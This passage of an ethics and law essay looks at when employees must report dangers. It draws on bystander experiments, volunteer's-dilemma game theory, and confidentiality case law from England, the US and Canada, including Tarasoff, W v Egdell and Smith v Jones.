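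Unlike saving two children, reporting can't be divided among several people, because one report may be enough. They can share only the losses it causes. Suppose four drivers stop below the cracked dam. Three would each lose an hour's pay by driving back to warn the keeper, and the fourth, as before, would lose his job. One of the three should go. If all three refuse and drive on, the fourth is in the same position as when he was alone, with the same five thousand people in the town below. If he had a duty to give up his job for them then, he still has it now. He has a grievance against the other three, who ought at least to help him find work, but that does not limit his duty to giving up an hour's pay.

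Ruggie's remark about manipulation still partly applies here. If refusing always passes the burden to whoever is more conscientious, people will learn to refuse. This is a reason to count what a person has already given up, so that the same employee does not have to take every risk in her department for twenty years, though it does not justify letting a town drown. Colleagues can also lower the risk by reporting together, since twelve people are harder to dismiss than one. Anyone who declines to sign makes reporting more dangerous for the rest.

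### How often somebody else acts

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané tested how people respond when others could also help. They put students alone in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded student mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and calling for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what anyone else was doing.

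Among students who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. After six minutes, the figures were 100%, 85% and 62%. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 people), but the differences were large. Many of the students who stayed put were trembling when the experimenter came in, and they asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent.

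These percentages describe individuals. If five real listeners had each had a 31% chance of going for help, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would have gone is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. That is almost exactly the figure for a lone listener, so the extra four would have made almost no difference to the victim's chance of getting help.

In another experiment the two psychologists published that year, smoke came through a vent into a waiting room. Of the people waiting alone, 75% reported it, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three strangers. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting and ignored one another, at least one would report the smoke about 98% of the time. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three obstacles that Latané and Darley identified: audience inhibition (roughly, the fear of looking foolish), social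 influence, and diffusion of responsibility. Social influence probably explains much of the groups' lower reporting rate, since each person could see two others sitting calmly.

In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues coded surveillance footage of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. They counted actions such as holding an aggressor back or comforting a victim as intervention. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten disputes, and usually several did. The rates were similar in all three cities, and someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present.

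This contradicts the experiments less than it seems to, because the seizure experiment measured how likely each person was to help, while the footage showed whether anybody did. If twenty people watch a fight and each has only a one-in-ten chance of stepping in, someone will do so about 88% of the time. The smoke result is harder to reconcile with the footage, because in that experiment the group as a whole did worse than one person alone. A likely explanation is that smoke in a waiting room might be harmless, while a fight is easy to recognize.

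Neither kind of study involved a report that could end someone's career. But the smoke experiment is probably the better comparison for a danger at work, which may be technical and disputed, and where each person may stay calm because everyone else seems calm. Coworkers can at least talk to one another. Manning and colleagues cite a 1973 study in which Darley and others found that being able to communicate protected bystanders against the effect.

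### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also stay silent when they are neither confused nor embarrassed, as the sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his model, N people know of a danger that one report would remove. Each of them gains b if anyone reports, and whoever reports loses c, which is smaller than b. Everyone therefore wants a report but would prefer someone else to make it. They all decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

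Each person would report if she were sure that nobody else would, and keep quiet if she were sure that somebody else would. So it is stable for one particular person to report while the rest rely on her, but people in identical positions have no way of settling who that person is. The remaining possibility is that each stays silent with the same probability, q. This is stable only if reporting and silence are equally good for each person, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better option.

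Reporting yields b − c for certain. Silence yields b unless the other N − 1 people are all silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q^(N−1) = c/b, and q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that all N stay silent is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the person who reports loses a tenth as much by reporting as each person gains from the report, c/b = 0.1 and the results are as follows.

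| People who know | Each stays silent | All stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 30 | 92% | 9.2% |

Total silence becomes more likely as more people know, because each person becomes so much less likely to report that the extra people do not make up for it. For any one person, the chance that all the others stay silent is q^(N−1), which always equals c/b. Here it is 10% whether there is one other person or twenty-nine, so a larger group gives that person no more reason to count on someone else reporting.

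These results assume that people care only about their own gains and costs. If everyone gave proper weight to the lives of strangers, b would be far larger than c. With c/b at 0.001, ten people would all stay silent only about once in 2,000 times. The model also assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits and knows how many others know, that a report always works, and that nobody earns credit for reporting or blame for silence. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that laboratory participants volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but that larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often, contrary to the model. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the model does show that people can all stay silent even though each of them would rather report than let the harm happen.

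### Finding out whether anyone else will act

How much a person should find out before reporting depends on how much harm the report itself would do. If she sees a fire, she should call without asking who else has called, because a second call wastes only a minute of the operator's time and someone may die if nobody calls. *The Ethical Investor*'s presumption in favour of acting suits such cases well. It is less convincing when reporting would mean losing her job or breaking a promise, because an unnecessary report then does real damage for no benefit. Before making a report like that, she should try to answer four questions.

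1. Who else knows enough to act? A colleague who has heard that there is "some problem" with a chemical tank does not count until he knows which tank it is and what could happen.
2. Which of these people can reach someone able to stop the harm?
3. Has any of them reported it, or agreed to do so by a definite time? She should ask them directly. "Someone must have" is not an answer, since they may be thinking the same about her.
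4. Has whoever received the report done anything? If it is lying unread in an inbox, the tank is as dangerous as before.

Someone who has promised confidentiality can often ask people who already know about the harm without breaking that promise, because asking them doesn't usually disclose anything. An engineer at a large AI company may have trouble finding out who else knows, though, if she can't tell how many colleagues have seen the same test results. Whether she must also have tried her managers is a separate question about whether reporting is the last step available.

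The answers will rarely make her certain, but she doesn't need to be. If she thinks it 80% likely that someone else will report in time, her own report has a one-in-five chance of preventing the harm, and she has to decide whether that chance justifies what she would sacrifice by reporting. It justifies losing a job to protect five thousand people below a dam, but not to protect an angler's wrist.

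She should hesitate if her colleagues have properly examined the same evidence and believe there is no danger. Their silence then counts against premise 1, and acting alone exposes her to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most mistaken member of a group to decide for everyone. But if her colleagues are as worried as she is and are each waiting for someone else to speak up, their silence is not evidence that the danger is unreal.

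Finally, she needs a deadline, the latest moment she could report and still leave someone time to prevent the harm. If a colleague has promised to see an inspector on Tuesday and the company will fill the tank on Friday, she can wait until Tuesday evening and ask him whether he went. If the tank may burst tonight, his appointment is no reason to wait. If the deadline arrives before she finds out what the others will do, she should assume they will do nothing.

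## Why a promise of confidentiality binds, and how it can give way

An employee may be sure that a danger is real and that nobody else will report it, but have promised to tell no one. According to premise 5, the promise does not defeat her duty to report it. Whether that is true depends on what the promise protects, because a reason for secrecy that is strong in a doctor's surgery may be weak in a chemical plant.

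### What secrecy protects

*Four Arguments for Confidentiality* (Lee, 2011) summarises the four grounds for confidentiality that the philosopher Sissela Bok gave in *Secrets* (1982). People need some control over information about themselves, for privacy and for protection against danger. They also need to be able to share secrets, because close relationships depend on it, and loyalty is a reason to keep those secrets. A pledge of silence creates a further obligation, because whoever makes one gives up some of her freedom to act. Finally, the public benefits when people can confide in doctors, lawyers and others whose help they need. Bok's *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983) adds a less flattering explanation, that the duty also helps professions claim their status.

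These grounds fit a company less well than a patient. In a passage that Lee also reproduces, Bok tied control over secrets to identity, plans, action and property, and wrote that people without any such control could not remain sane or free. Sanity does not apply to a company, but the people who own and run it have plans and property, which give it a fair interest in its trade secrets. Without confidentiality, a firm could quickly lose to a rival a process it had spent ten years developing. In *Morison v Moat* (1851), for example, an English judge stopped a man from using the secret recipe for a medicine, which his father had given him in breach of a promise to a business partner.

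Some company secrets also protect outsiders. A bank should not publish how its alarms work, and an AI company should not publish how its model breaks into networks. But keeping a leaking tank secret protects neither an invention nor a security measure. Although a company may lose money if people find out about the leak, it has no right to avoid that loss by leaving them in danger.

An employer can't claim everything its employees know. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, explained in its 1981 report on breach of confidence that employees may take their general skill and knowledge with them when they leave. In one case, the former manager of a printing factory had joined a competitor, and the judge distinguished remembering how a machine was set up from memorising a formula or a list of customers. A chemist who has left a plant may therefore explain in public how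 tanks of a certain type corrode, even if she may not say what she saw in her old employer's tank.

The promise gives a further reason for silence, one that doesn't depend on the value of the secret. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that promises bind because of the assurance they give. One person deliberately leads another to expect that she will do something, knowing that he wants to be sure of it, and both understand what she is doing. She must then do it unless he releases her or she has a special justification. On this account, a company can complain of a disclosure that did it no damage, because it wanted to be sure of silence and the person who promised gave it that assurance. But Scanlon allowed for special justifications, so he, like Ross, thought a person could be right to break a promise.

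### Three ways the obligation can give way

A chemist joins a company that makes industrial solvents. It pays her three times what a university would, partly for her discretion, and her own lawyer has explained every clause of the contract. One clause forbids her from disclosing any non-public information about the company's operations. Two years later she finds that solvent is leaking into the wells that supply a town. The managers know and have decided to do nothing.

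The ordinary meaning of the confidentiality clause includes the leak, and she read the clause and could have asked for an exception. She therefore has a weak argument that she promised nothing about leaks, even if neither side was thinking of poisoned wells when the company asked for secrecy to protect its recipes, prices and customers. She has a better argument about whom she may tell. A reasonable employer knows that inspectors ask about leaks, so it can hardly have relied on her never speaking to one, though it may well have relied on her not speaking to a newspaper. If the contract states plainly that it covers leaks and inspectors, neither argument helps her.

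A promise can also be void from the start, so that it never creates an obligation. A man who takes money to keep quiet about a planned murder has no duty to keep quiet. Suppose the company finds the leak and then pays the chemist $500,000 to hide it from the town. Her promise to hide it is void for the same reason, and neither her consent nor the size of the payment changes that. Her original contract is different, because there was no leak when she signed it and most of what it covers is innocent. The whole contract can't be void, because she would then be free to sell the recipes as well. If she claims that it is void only where it applies to the leak, her reason is that the leak is so harmful, and she is really weighing the harm against the promise.

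Her original contract is best understood as binding but outweighed by the danger. Her informed signature and high pay count in favor of keeping the promise, because the company had better grounds for relying on her than on someone who clicked through a form on his first day, and it paid for her promise. If the leak only made the water taste slightly odd, these would probably be reason enough for her to stay quiet. They aren't enough when the leak is poisoning the townspeople, who received none of her salary.

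A binding promise still has consequences when a weightier duty overrides it. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the other party somehow. The chemist should disclose no more than the town's safety requires. The water authority needs to know which solvent is leaking, how much and since when, but not the recipe or the customers' names. She also owes the company an explanation, which she should give before she reports the leak, or afterwards if the company would use the time to destroy evidence. If her promise had never covered the leak, or had been void, she would owe no explanation for revealing it.

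### A stranger's claim to be warned

The owner of a pond pays a passer-by £1,000 to promise never to pull anyone out of it. A week later the passer-by sees a child drowning there. Nobody would think the agreement excuses him from rescuing the child, since the owner can give up only his own claims on the passer-by.

The same argument applies to a promise of secrecy:

1. People in serious danger have a claim to a warning from anyone who knows of the danger and can warn them without too great a sacrifice.
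2. Only they can give up that claim.
3. They were not parties to the contract and have given up nothing.

Therefore the contract does not cancel their claim.

Bok describes a promise as giving away part of one's freedom. This supports the second premise, since people can give away only what is theirs. A barrister expressed the same idea in *Annesley v Earl of Anglesea* (1743), which the digest of *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* quotes, when he argued that "no private obligations can dispense with that universal one" of revealing unlawful designs against the public welfare. He was speaking of plots, but the argument above applies equally to accidents.

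Someone who agrees with Thomson that the child has no right to be rescued may reject the word "claim". The argument still works if we talk about the passer-by's duty of decency towards her instead, because the pond's owner cannot release him from that duty, just as the owner could not give up a right of hers.

A more important limit of the argument is that a contract can outweigh a claim even if it doesn't cancel it. A nurse who has agreed to watch one patient may have to leave another's bell unanswered, though the other patient never consented to that. So the argument shows that the contract alone doesn't settle the matter, but not that the danger outweighs the promise. The contract may also make a warning more costly, and premise 4 may fail if the chemist would owe her employer millions in damages. It would be odd if a company could remove her duty just by writing a larger penalty into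 the contract, which is a good reason for courts not to enforce such penalties.

### Whether disclosure leaves insiders knowing less

The most serious objection is that the chemist learned about the leak through her promise of secrecy, which is why the company let her into the plant and showed her its records. If chemists regularly broke such promises, companies would show them less, and people outside management might never learn of the next leak. A similar worry is that patients will stay away from therapists if they can't rely on confidentiality. A dissertation, *Confidentiality in the Professions of Law, Medicine, Psychotherapy*, concludes that even in therapy the obligation is strong but not absolute.

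One can also put the objection as a complaint that she acted unfairly, using her promise to get in and then using what she found against the people who trusted her. This complaint is weak if she promised in good faith. The company was entitled to her silence about its recipes, but not to use her silence to keep poisoning a town.

The effect on what insiders know is harder to dismiss, and it depends on how many dangers companies would hide and how often reports work. Suppose 100 serious dangers arise in an industry. If insiders never report outside, companies let them see all 100, and insiders persuade managers to fix 80. The other 20 hurt people. Now suppose insiders report every danger that managers refuse to fix, and companies respond by hiding h dangers from them. Managers fix only half of the hidden dangers, but insiders still persuade them to fix 80% of the rest. If every report gets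 the danger fixed, h/2 dangers hurt people, and reporting is better as long as companies hide fewer than 40. If only half of the reports do, h/2 + (100 − h)/10 dangers hurt people, and reporting is better only if companies hide fewer than 25.

These figures are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to measure. Companies may hide fewer dangers than the objection suggests. A patient can hide his plan from his therapist, but a company needs chemists to run its plant and engineers to test its models, and they will notice dangers. It could still divide the work so that few people understand the whole, or avoid tests that might reveal a danger, in which case even the managers would not know about it. The law can reduce that risk by requiring tests and records.

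The calculation also leaves out managers who fix a leak because they fear a report. A company that repairs its leaks has little to fear from an honest chemist, although a mistaken report could still harm it. Secrecy can also reduce trust. The textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* points out that the public may turn against a profession that withholds what people think they have a right to know.

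So the objection supports a narrow exception. Insiders should break confidence only over grave dangers that managers have refused to deal with, and should go to an authority that can act and will keep everything else secret, if there is one. A company has much less reason to hide records from staff who might call an inspector than from staff who might call a newspaper. But the objection does not justify silence about the wells. If insiders may never speak to anyone outside the company, what they know protects the town only when managers listen, and these managers refused.

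### Breach of confidence in English law

In English law a duty of confidence can exist without a contract, whenever a reasonable person would realise that someone was telling him something in confidence. A newspaper that knowingly receives such a secret has the duty too, so a court can stop it from publishing. Judges have limited the duty in all three of the ways open to the chemist.

In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm tried to stop a former sales clerk from revealing what he had learned while working there, and the clerk answered that the firm had been defrauding its customers. Vice-Chancellor Wood held that "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity". He reasoned that courts should not enforce a bargain to hide wrongdoing, which is close to the argument that such a promise is void. Koomen's *Breach of Confidence and the Public Interest Defence* explains that, on this view,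 no duty of confidence arises, whoever receives the information. In principle, then, the rule in *Gartside* is the same whether the disclosure is made to an authority or to the press.

The rule was narrow. In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1919–20), an accountant carelessly let a client's libellous letter reach the people it libelled, and the judges held that he was not excused by the fact that the letter was evidence of a private wrong. But Viscount Finlay added that danger to the State or a public duty might override an agent's duty to his client.

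*Initial Services v Putterill* (1968) widened the exception. The former sales manager of a laundry and towel business gave a newspaper documents that he said exposed misconduct. He alleged that a group of firms had agreed to keep prices up and had not registered the agreement, though the law required it. He also alleged that his employer had blamed a new tax for price increases that would bring it substantial extra profit. The Court of Appeal let him argue that disclosure was in the public interest. Lord Denning said that the exception covered crimes, frauds and misdeeds, including planned ones, as long as the public interest justified disclosure. He said that crimes should be reported to the police and unregistered price agreements to the registrar, though some misdeeds might justify going to the press. He left open what would happen to an employee who sold the story.

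A year later Lord Denning described wrongdoing as merely one example of a "just cause or excuse" for breaking a confidence. In 1979 another judge, Sir Robert Megarry, gave an example much like the engineer's situation, in which an employee learns of an impending chemical disaster that is nobody's fault and that the authorities don't know about. He thought there might be just cause to tell them.

*Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1985) is the clearest case of the public interest outweighing confidentiality. The company made a device that the police used to measure drivers' blood alcohol. Two former employees gave the press four internal documents suggesting that faults in the device could lead to wrongful convictions. Nobody disputed that the documents were confidential, and the employees did not allege serious misconduct by the company. The Court of Appeal still allowed publication, because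 people might lose their liberty for offences they had not committed. Lord Justice Stephenson said, however, that an informer should sometimes go to the police or another responsible body rather than the press.

Koomen thinks the employees could have gone first to the police and then to the Home Office. This is partly persuasive, but the police depended on the device for their prosecutions, and accused drivers needed the information. In *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers Ltd* (1984), a newspaper wanted to publish secretly recorded telephone calls that it said implicated a jockey. The court thought that giving the tapes to the police or the Jockey Club would serve the public interest just as well as publishing them.

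The recipient mattered most in *Re a Company's Application* (1989), where a former senior employee threatened to report a financial firm to its regulator and the tax authority. Mr Justice Scott held that the employee owed the firm a duty of confidence, but that it did not cover reports to these bodies about matters they were responsible for investigating. He added that the employee would have had no defence if he had threatened to tell the public. This argument about the scope of the duty has a practical advantage for the employee. Koomen notes that an employee who relies on the public interest has to prove it, whereas under Scott's approach the firm may have to prove that the duty covered reports to the regulator.

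Employees could not easily predict the results of this weighing. In *British Steel v Granada* (1981), the House of Lords held that documents revealing mismanagement at a public company did not reveal misconduct, so they did not justify disclosure. In an earlier case about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, a judge said that even proven negligence by the company would not justify disclosure. The drug had been off the market for years by then, so publication would not have warned anyone against taking it, but his reasoning would also have applied to a negligent company still selling its product.

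Later statutes have changed the position. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to take account of freedom of expression, and section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure.

### American contract and trade-secret law

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by a private body, the American Law Institute. Under section 178, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcement. Courts assess that interest by considering the parties' justified expectations, any loss they would suffer if the term were not enforced, and any special public interest in enforcing it. They then consider how strong the opposing policy is, whether refusing enforcement would further it,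 how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly that misconduct is connected with the term. The chemist's informed signature and high pay would help justify her employer's expectations, but they would not settle the case.

Section 178 does not distinguish between reports to the authorities and reports to the press, but applying its factors can lead to different results for each. A confidential report to the water authority may protect the town just as well as a newspaper story would, which leaves less reason to excuse breaking the promise by going to the newspaper. The recipient can also be the person at risk of injury. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying firm had promised to keep its findings about an oil well secret, discovered that the well ran under neighbouring land, and told the neighbours. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise against the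 firm.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives more certain protection to fewer people. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person is not liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court document filed under seal, and it extends to contractors and consultants. If an employer leaves notice of the immunity out of an employee's confidentiality agreement, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

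The section gives immunity for telling an authority but not for telling a journalist. It also gives no immunity for reporting a danger, however grave, that breaks no law, or for obtaining material unlawfully. Since it refers only to liability under trade-secret law, an employer may still try to sue for breach of contract.

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is narrower in subject but does deal with contracts. Its text in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding, except for certain information about the legal representation of a client. The rule does not mention the press, so here too an employee who goes to a newspaper is in a worse position than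 one who goes to the SEC.

An employer cannot avoid the rule by offering payment. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart* describes a settled case in which an employer required departing staff to declare, as a condition of separation pay, that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. The SEC took the position that this broke the rule. If the chemist's company had misled its investors about the leak, she could therefore tell the SEC even if her contract forbade it. But her report would concern the harm to investors, and the SEC would not clean up the wells.

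### Promises not to criticise

A non-disclosure agreement protects information that is not public, whereas a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts. Companies often ask departing employees to agree to a non-disparagement clause, as OpenAI did until 2024. The Law Commission described the difference when it discussed contracts about matters of common knowledge. Such a contract secures the other party's silence rather than the secrecy of the information.

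Most of the grounds for confidentiality therefore don't apply. If the chemist leaves and calls the company careless, citing fines on the public record, she reveals no recipe and gives the company no new reason to hide anything from the next chemist. She still made a promise, whatever the company paid for it, and the company still has an interest in its reputation. But reputation is a weak reason for suppressing true criticism, and defamation law already covers much false criticism. The promise deserves more weight when two sides agreed to stop attacking each other in order to end a bitter quarrel.

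Courts may enforce confidentiality even when the information is already public. In *Schering Chemicals v Falkman* (1981), the maker of Primodos, a pregnancy-testing drug, hired a firm to train its executives to answer bad publicity. One of the trainers passed what he had learned to a television company, which made a film. The press and television had already reported the information, but a majority of the Court of Appeal stopped the film, with Lord Denning dissenting. The trainer had taken a fee to help the company defend itself, so the majority understandably thought he had behaved badly. But stopping the film kept nothing secret, and viewers had an interest in hearing about a drug's safety.

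When the facts are public, other people can usually repeat them, so an ex-employee who has promised not to criticise the company is less often the last person able to act. But sometimes only an insider can see how bad the published numbers are. An engineer may know that a published test result that looks harmless to outsiders means a model could soon break into hospital networks. If she has made such a promise, she would have to break it to warn outsiders of the danger.

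## When professionals may or must break confidence

Therapists, doctors, lawyers and engineers face the chemist's problem often enough that courts or professional bodies have written rules for it. These rules set how serious, likely and imminent a danger must be before the professional may, or must, break confidence. The thresholds differ a good deal, partly through accidents of history and partly for reasons that also bear on the engineer at the AI company, whose occupation has no binding rule.

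### Therapists

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain him for observation in a mental hospital. The officers picked Poddar up, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered the destruction of Moore's notes, and told staff not to have Poddar detained. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and on 27 October Poddar killed her. (These are the parents' allegations. The courts had not yet tested them.)

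In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California allowed Tarasoff's parents to sue the therapists. The majority relied on the common law's exception for special relationships, and held that the therapists' relationship with their patient Poddar was enough to create a duty to protect Tarasoff, even though she was never their patient. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking some other step.

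The parents could still sue even though Moore had told the police. The therapists knew that Poddar was free and dangerous after the officers released him, so Moore's unsuccessful report did not necessarily end their duty. The police owed Tarasoff no warning because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

Professional associations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because others might save lives. It also held that a therapist should reveal a confidence only when this is necessary to avert danger, and should protect the patient's privacy as far as possible. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He thought that holding therapists liable for violence they should have predicted but did not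 would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice Clark, dissenting, expected the duty to cause more violence than it prevented. He argued that potentially violent people would avoid treatment or be less open with their therapists, and that a warning would destroy the trust treatment depends on. He also argued that therapists who feared lawsuits would warn too often or have patients committed as a precaution. He cited an estimate that institutions confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act.

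If warnings are no more accurate than that, one of every 21 patients whose threats lead to a warning would have killed. Even if the warning saves his victim, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents if two of the other twenty kill someone because their treatment has broken down. Neither the majority nor Clark had figures to show whether this would happen.

California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. This gave Mosk most of what he wanted, since therapists were no longer liable for threats they had failed to foresee. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*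 (1998) found that clinicians rarely discharged the duty as the law specified. Of the patients whose threats led to a notification, 14% were later arrested. That low figure could mean that most of the threats were empty, or that the warnings worked.

Other states adopted different rules. By 2012, 23 had statutes imposing a duty to warn or protect. Elsewhere, courts had imposed the duty, the law only permitted a warning, or there was no clear rule. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used this variation to test Clark's prediction. He compared changes in homicide rates in states that adopted different rules at different times, using a fixed-effects model to remove lasting differences between states and changes common to the whole country. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, and suggested that patients were forgoing treatment that would have prevented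 violence.

The method can't rule out other changes that affected some states more than others at about the time they adopted a duty. Homicide rose and fell sharply and unevenly across states during those decades for reasons unrelated to therapy, such as the crack trade. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If people whom the duty might drive out of therapy commit one homicide in ten, their rate would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. However, many therapists outside California believed that *Tarasoff* bound them too, which reduces the contrast between states and would make the estimate too low. The study is a reason to take Clark's prediction seriously, and to hesitate before turning a permission to warn into a duty, though it does not prove his prediction correct.

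### Doctors

W had shot seven people, killing five, and was in a secure hospital in England. About ten years later he applied to a tribunal as a step towards release, and his solicitors hired a psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to support him. Egdell instead reported that W had a continuing interest in home-made bombs and was still dangerous. The solicitors withdrew the application and kept the report to themselves. When Egdell learned that the hospital did not have the report, he sent it a copy, and another went to the Home Secretary.

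In *W v Egdell* (1990), W sued the psychiatrist Egdell for disclosing a confidential report about him, and lost. The Court of Appeal accepted that Egdell owed W a duty of confidence, but held that a psychiatrist may tell the responsible authorities what he knows if he fears that they will otherwise decide on inadequate information, creating a real risk of danger to the public. Lord Justice Bingham said that Egdell could not have sold the report to a newspaper.

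This threshold is lower than the Californian one. W was in custody and had threatened nobody in particular, and any harm might have been years away. The lower threshold is reasonable because the report went to the hospital and the Home Secretary, who were already responsible for W and could be expected to keep it confidential. They could also disagree with it, so if Egdell was wrong, they had a chance to find out before anyone acted on his mistake.

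*Egdell* allowed doctors to disclose, but did not establish when they must. *ABC v St George's Healthcare* (2020) came closer to that question. A man who had killed his wife was in psychiatric care when his doctors came to suspect Huntington's disease, an incurable illness that damages the mind and the control of movement. Each of his children had a 50% chance of inheriting it. One of his daughters, ABC, became pregnant in 2009. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*, the doctors asked him whether they could tell his daughters, and he refused. ABC learned of the diagnosis from one of his doctors in 2010 and later tested positive. She sued, saying that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known in time.

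Mrs Justice Yip found that one of the three NHS trusts owed ABC a duty because its dealings with her had been unusually close (Mcmillan, 2020, *ABC v St George's Healthcare Trust and Ors*). The trust had to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's interest in secrecy and the public's interest in medical confidentiality. It also had to act on the result (HKU Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust and others*). The trust's silence did not breach this duty, because it had weighed these interests and the medical experts disagreed about the right answer. ABC also failed to prove that she would have had a termination if told.

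A doctor in this position does wrong if he never considers the relative, but not if he considers her properly and reasonably decides to stay silent. The same distinction is useful for an employee who suspects a danger. Even if her silence turns out to be defensible, she has no good defence for refusing to think about the danger. The legal duty to consider the relative is not very demanding, though. Mcmillan thinks it leaves doctors enough discretion that courts are unlikely to find a breach in future cases.

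### Lawyers and the experts they hire

Lawyers keep secrets more strictly than doctors do, because a person accused of a crime can't defend himself properly unless he can speak freely to his lawyer. In Canada, solicitor-client privilege protects what he tells his lawyer, and it extends to experts the lawyer consults for the defence.

A man known in court as Jones was awaiting trial in Vancouver for a sexual assault on a prostitute. His lawyer sent him to a psychiatrist, "Dr Smith", and assured him that whatever he said would stay secret. Renke recounts in *Secrets and Lives* that Jones said in a ninety-minute interview that he had meant to kill the woman, had prepared his basement for it, and had thought of her as a trial run for killing others. Smith told the lawyer the next day that Jones would more likely than not act on his fantasies unless he was treated. Months later, Smith learned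 that the sentencing judge would not hear any of this, and he asked a court to let him disclose it.

In *Smith v Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada permitted Smith to tell the police and prosecutors about Jones. The majority asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of death or serious bodily harm, and whether it was imminent. It accepted prostitutes in one part of Vancouver as an identifiable group, and it limited disclosure to what public safety required. Three judges, dissenting in part, would have let Smith report his opinion that Jones was dangerous but not Jones's confession, reasoning that the state should not make an accused person help to convict himself.

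Renke agrees with the general principle but thinks the test is badly formulated. Justice Cory, for the majority, thought that a threat to everyone in a city might be too vague to override the privilege. Renke answers that a city is not too large a group if the client has biological weapons. Cory also accepted that a danger some years away could be "imminent" if it was serious and definite enough, so the word has little to do with time. Renke takes it to mean that the danger exists now. The test does not directly address how probable the harm is, and Renke would require reasonable and probable grounds for believing that the client will kill or seriously injure someone. This requirement would improve the test, because a clearly described danger can still be unlikely.

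The courts never settled whether Smith had to speak. The trial judge held that he did, and could think of nothing that would justify a psychiatrist staying silent about an imminent danger to someone's life. The Court of Appeal changed the duty to a permission, on the technical ground that a court asked to declare a person's rights can't impose a duty on him. The Supreme Court upheld that order without discussing the point. The trial judge's reasoning is hard to rebut. Discretion protects professionals who honestly but wrongly conclude that a client is harmless. That is a reason not to punish honest mistakes, but it doesn't excuse someone who knows the danger is real and keeps quiet.

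In most states, American lawyers may break confidence to prevent serious harm but are not required to. Rule 1.6(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt with changes, lets a lawyer reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Until 2002 the exception covered only a client's future crimes, and the harm had to be imminent. Under the official comment, the current rule also covers a present and substantial threat that someone will suffer such harm later. The comment gives an example close to the chemist's case, in which a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water risk a life-threatening disease. Illinois requires lawyers to disclose information when necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, and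 New Jersey requires disclosure to prevent certain criminal, illegal or fraudulent acts.

*Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962) shows why a rule limited to crimes was too narrow. David Spaulding, aged twenty, was injured in a car crash in Minnesota and sued the drivers. The doctor who examined him for the defence found an aortic aneurysm, a swelling that could burst and kill him. Spaulding's own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers did not tell him and settled for $6,500. About two years later, an army reserve check-up revealed the aneurysm, and surgeons operated. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a decision to reopen the settlement, but accepted that the lawyers might have had no ethical or legal duty to tell him.

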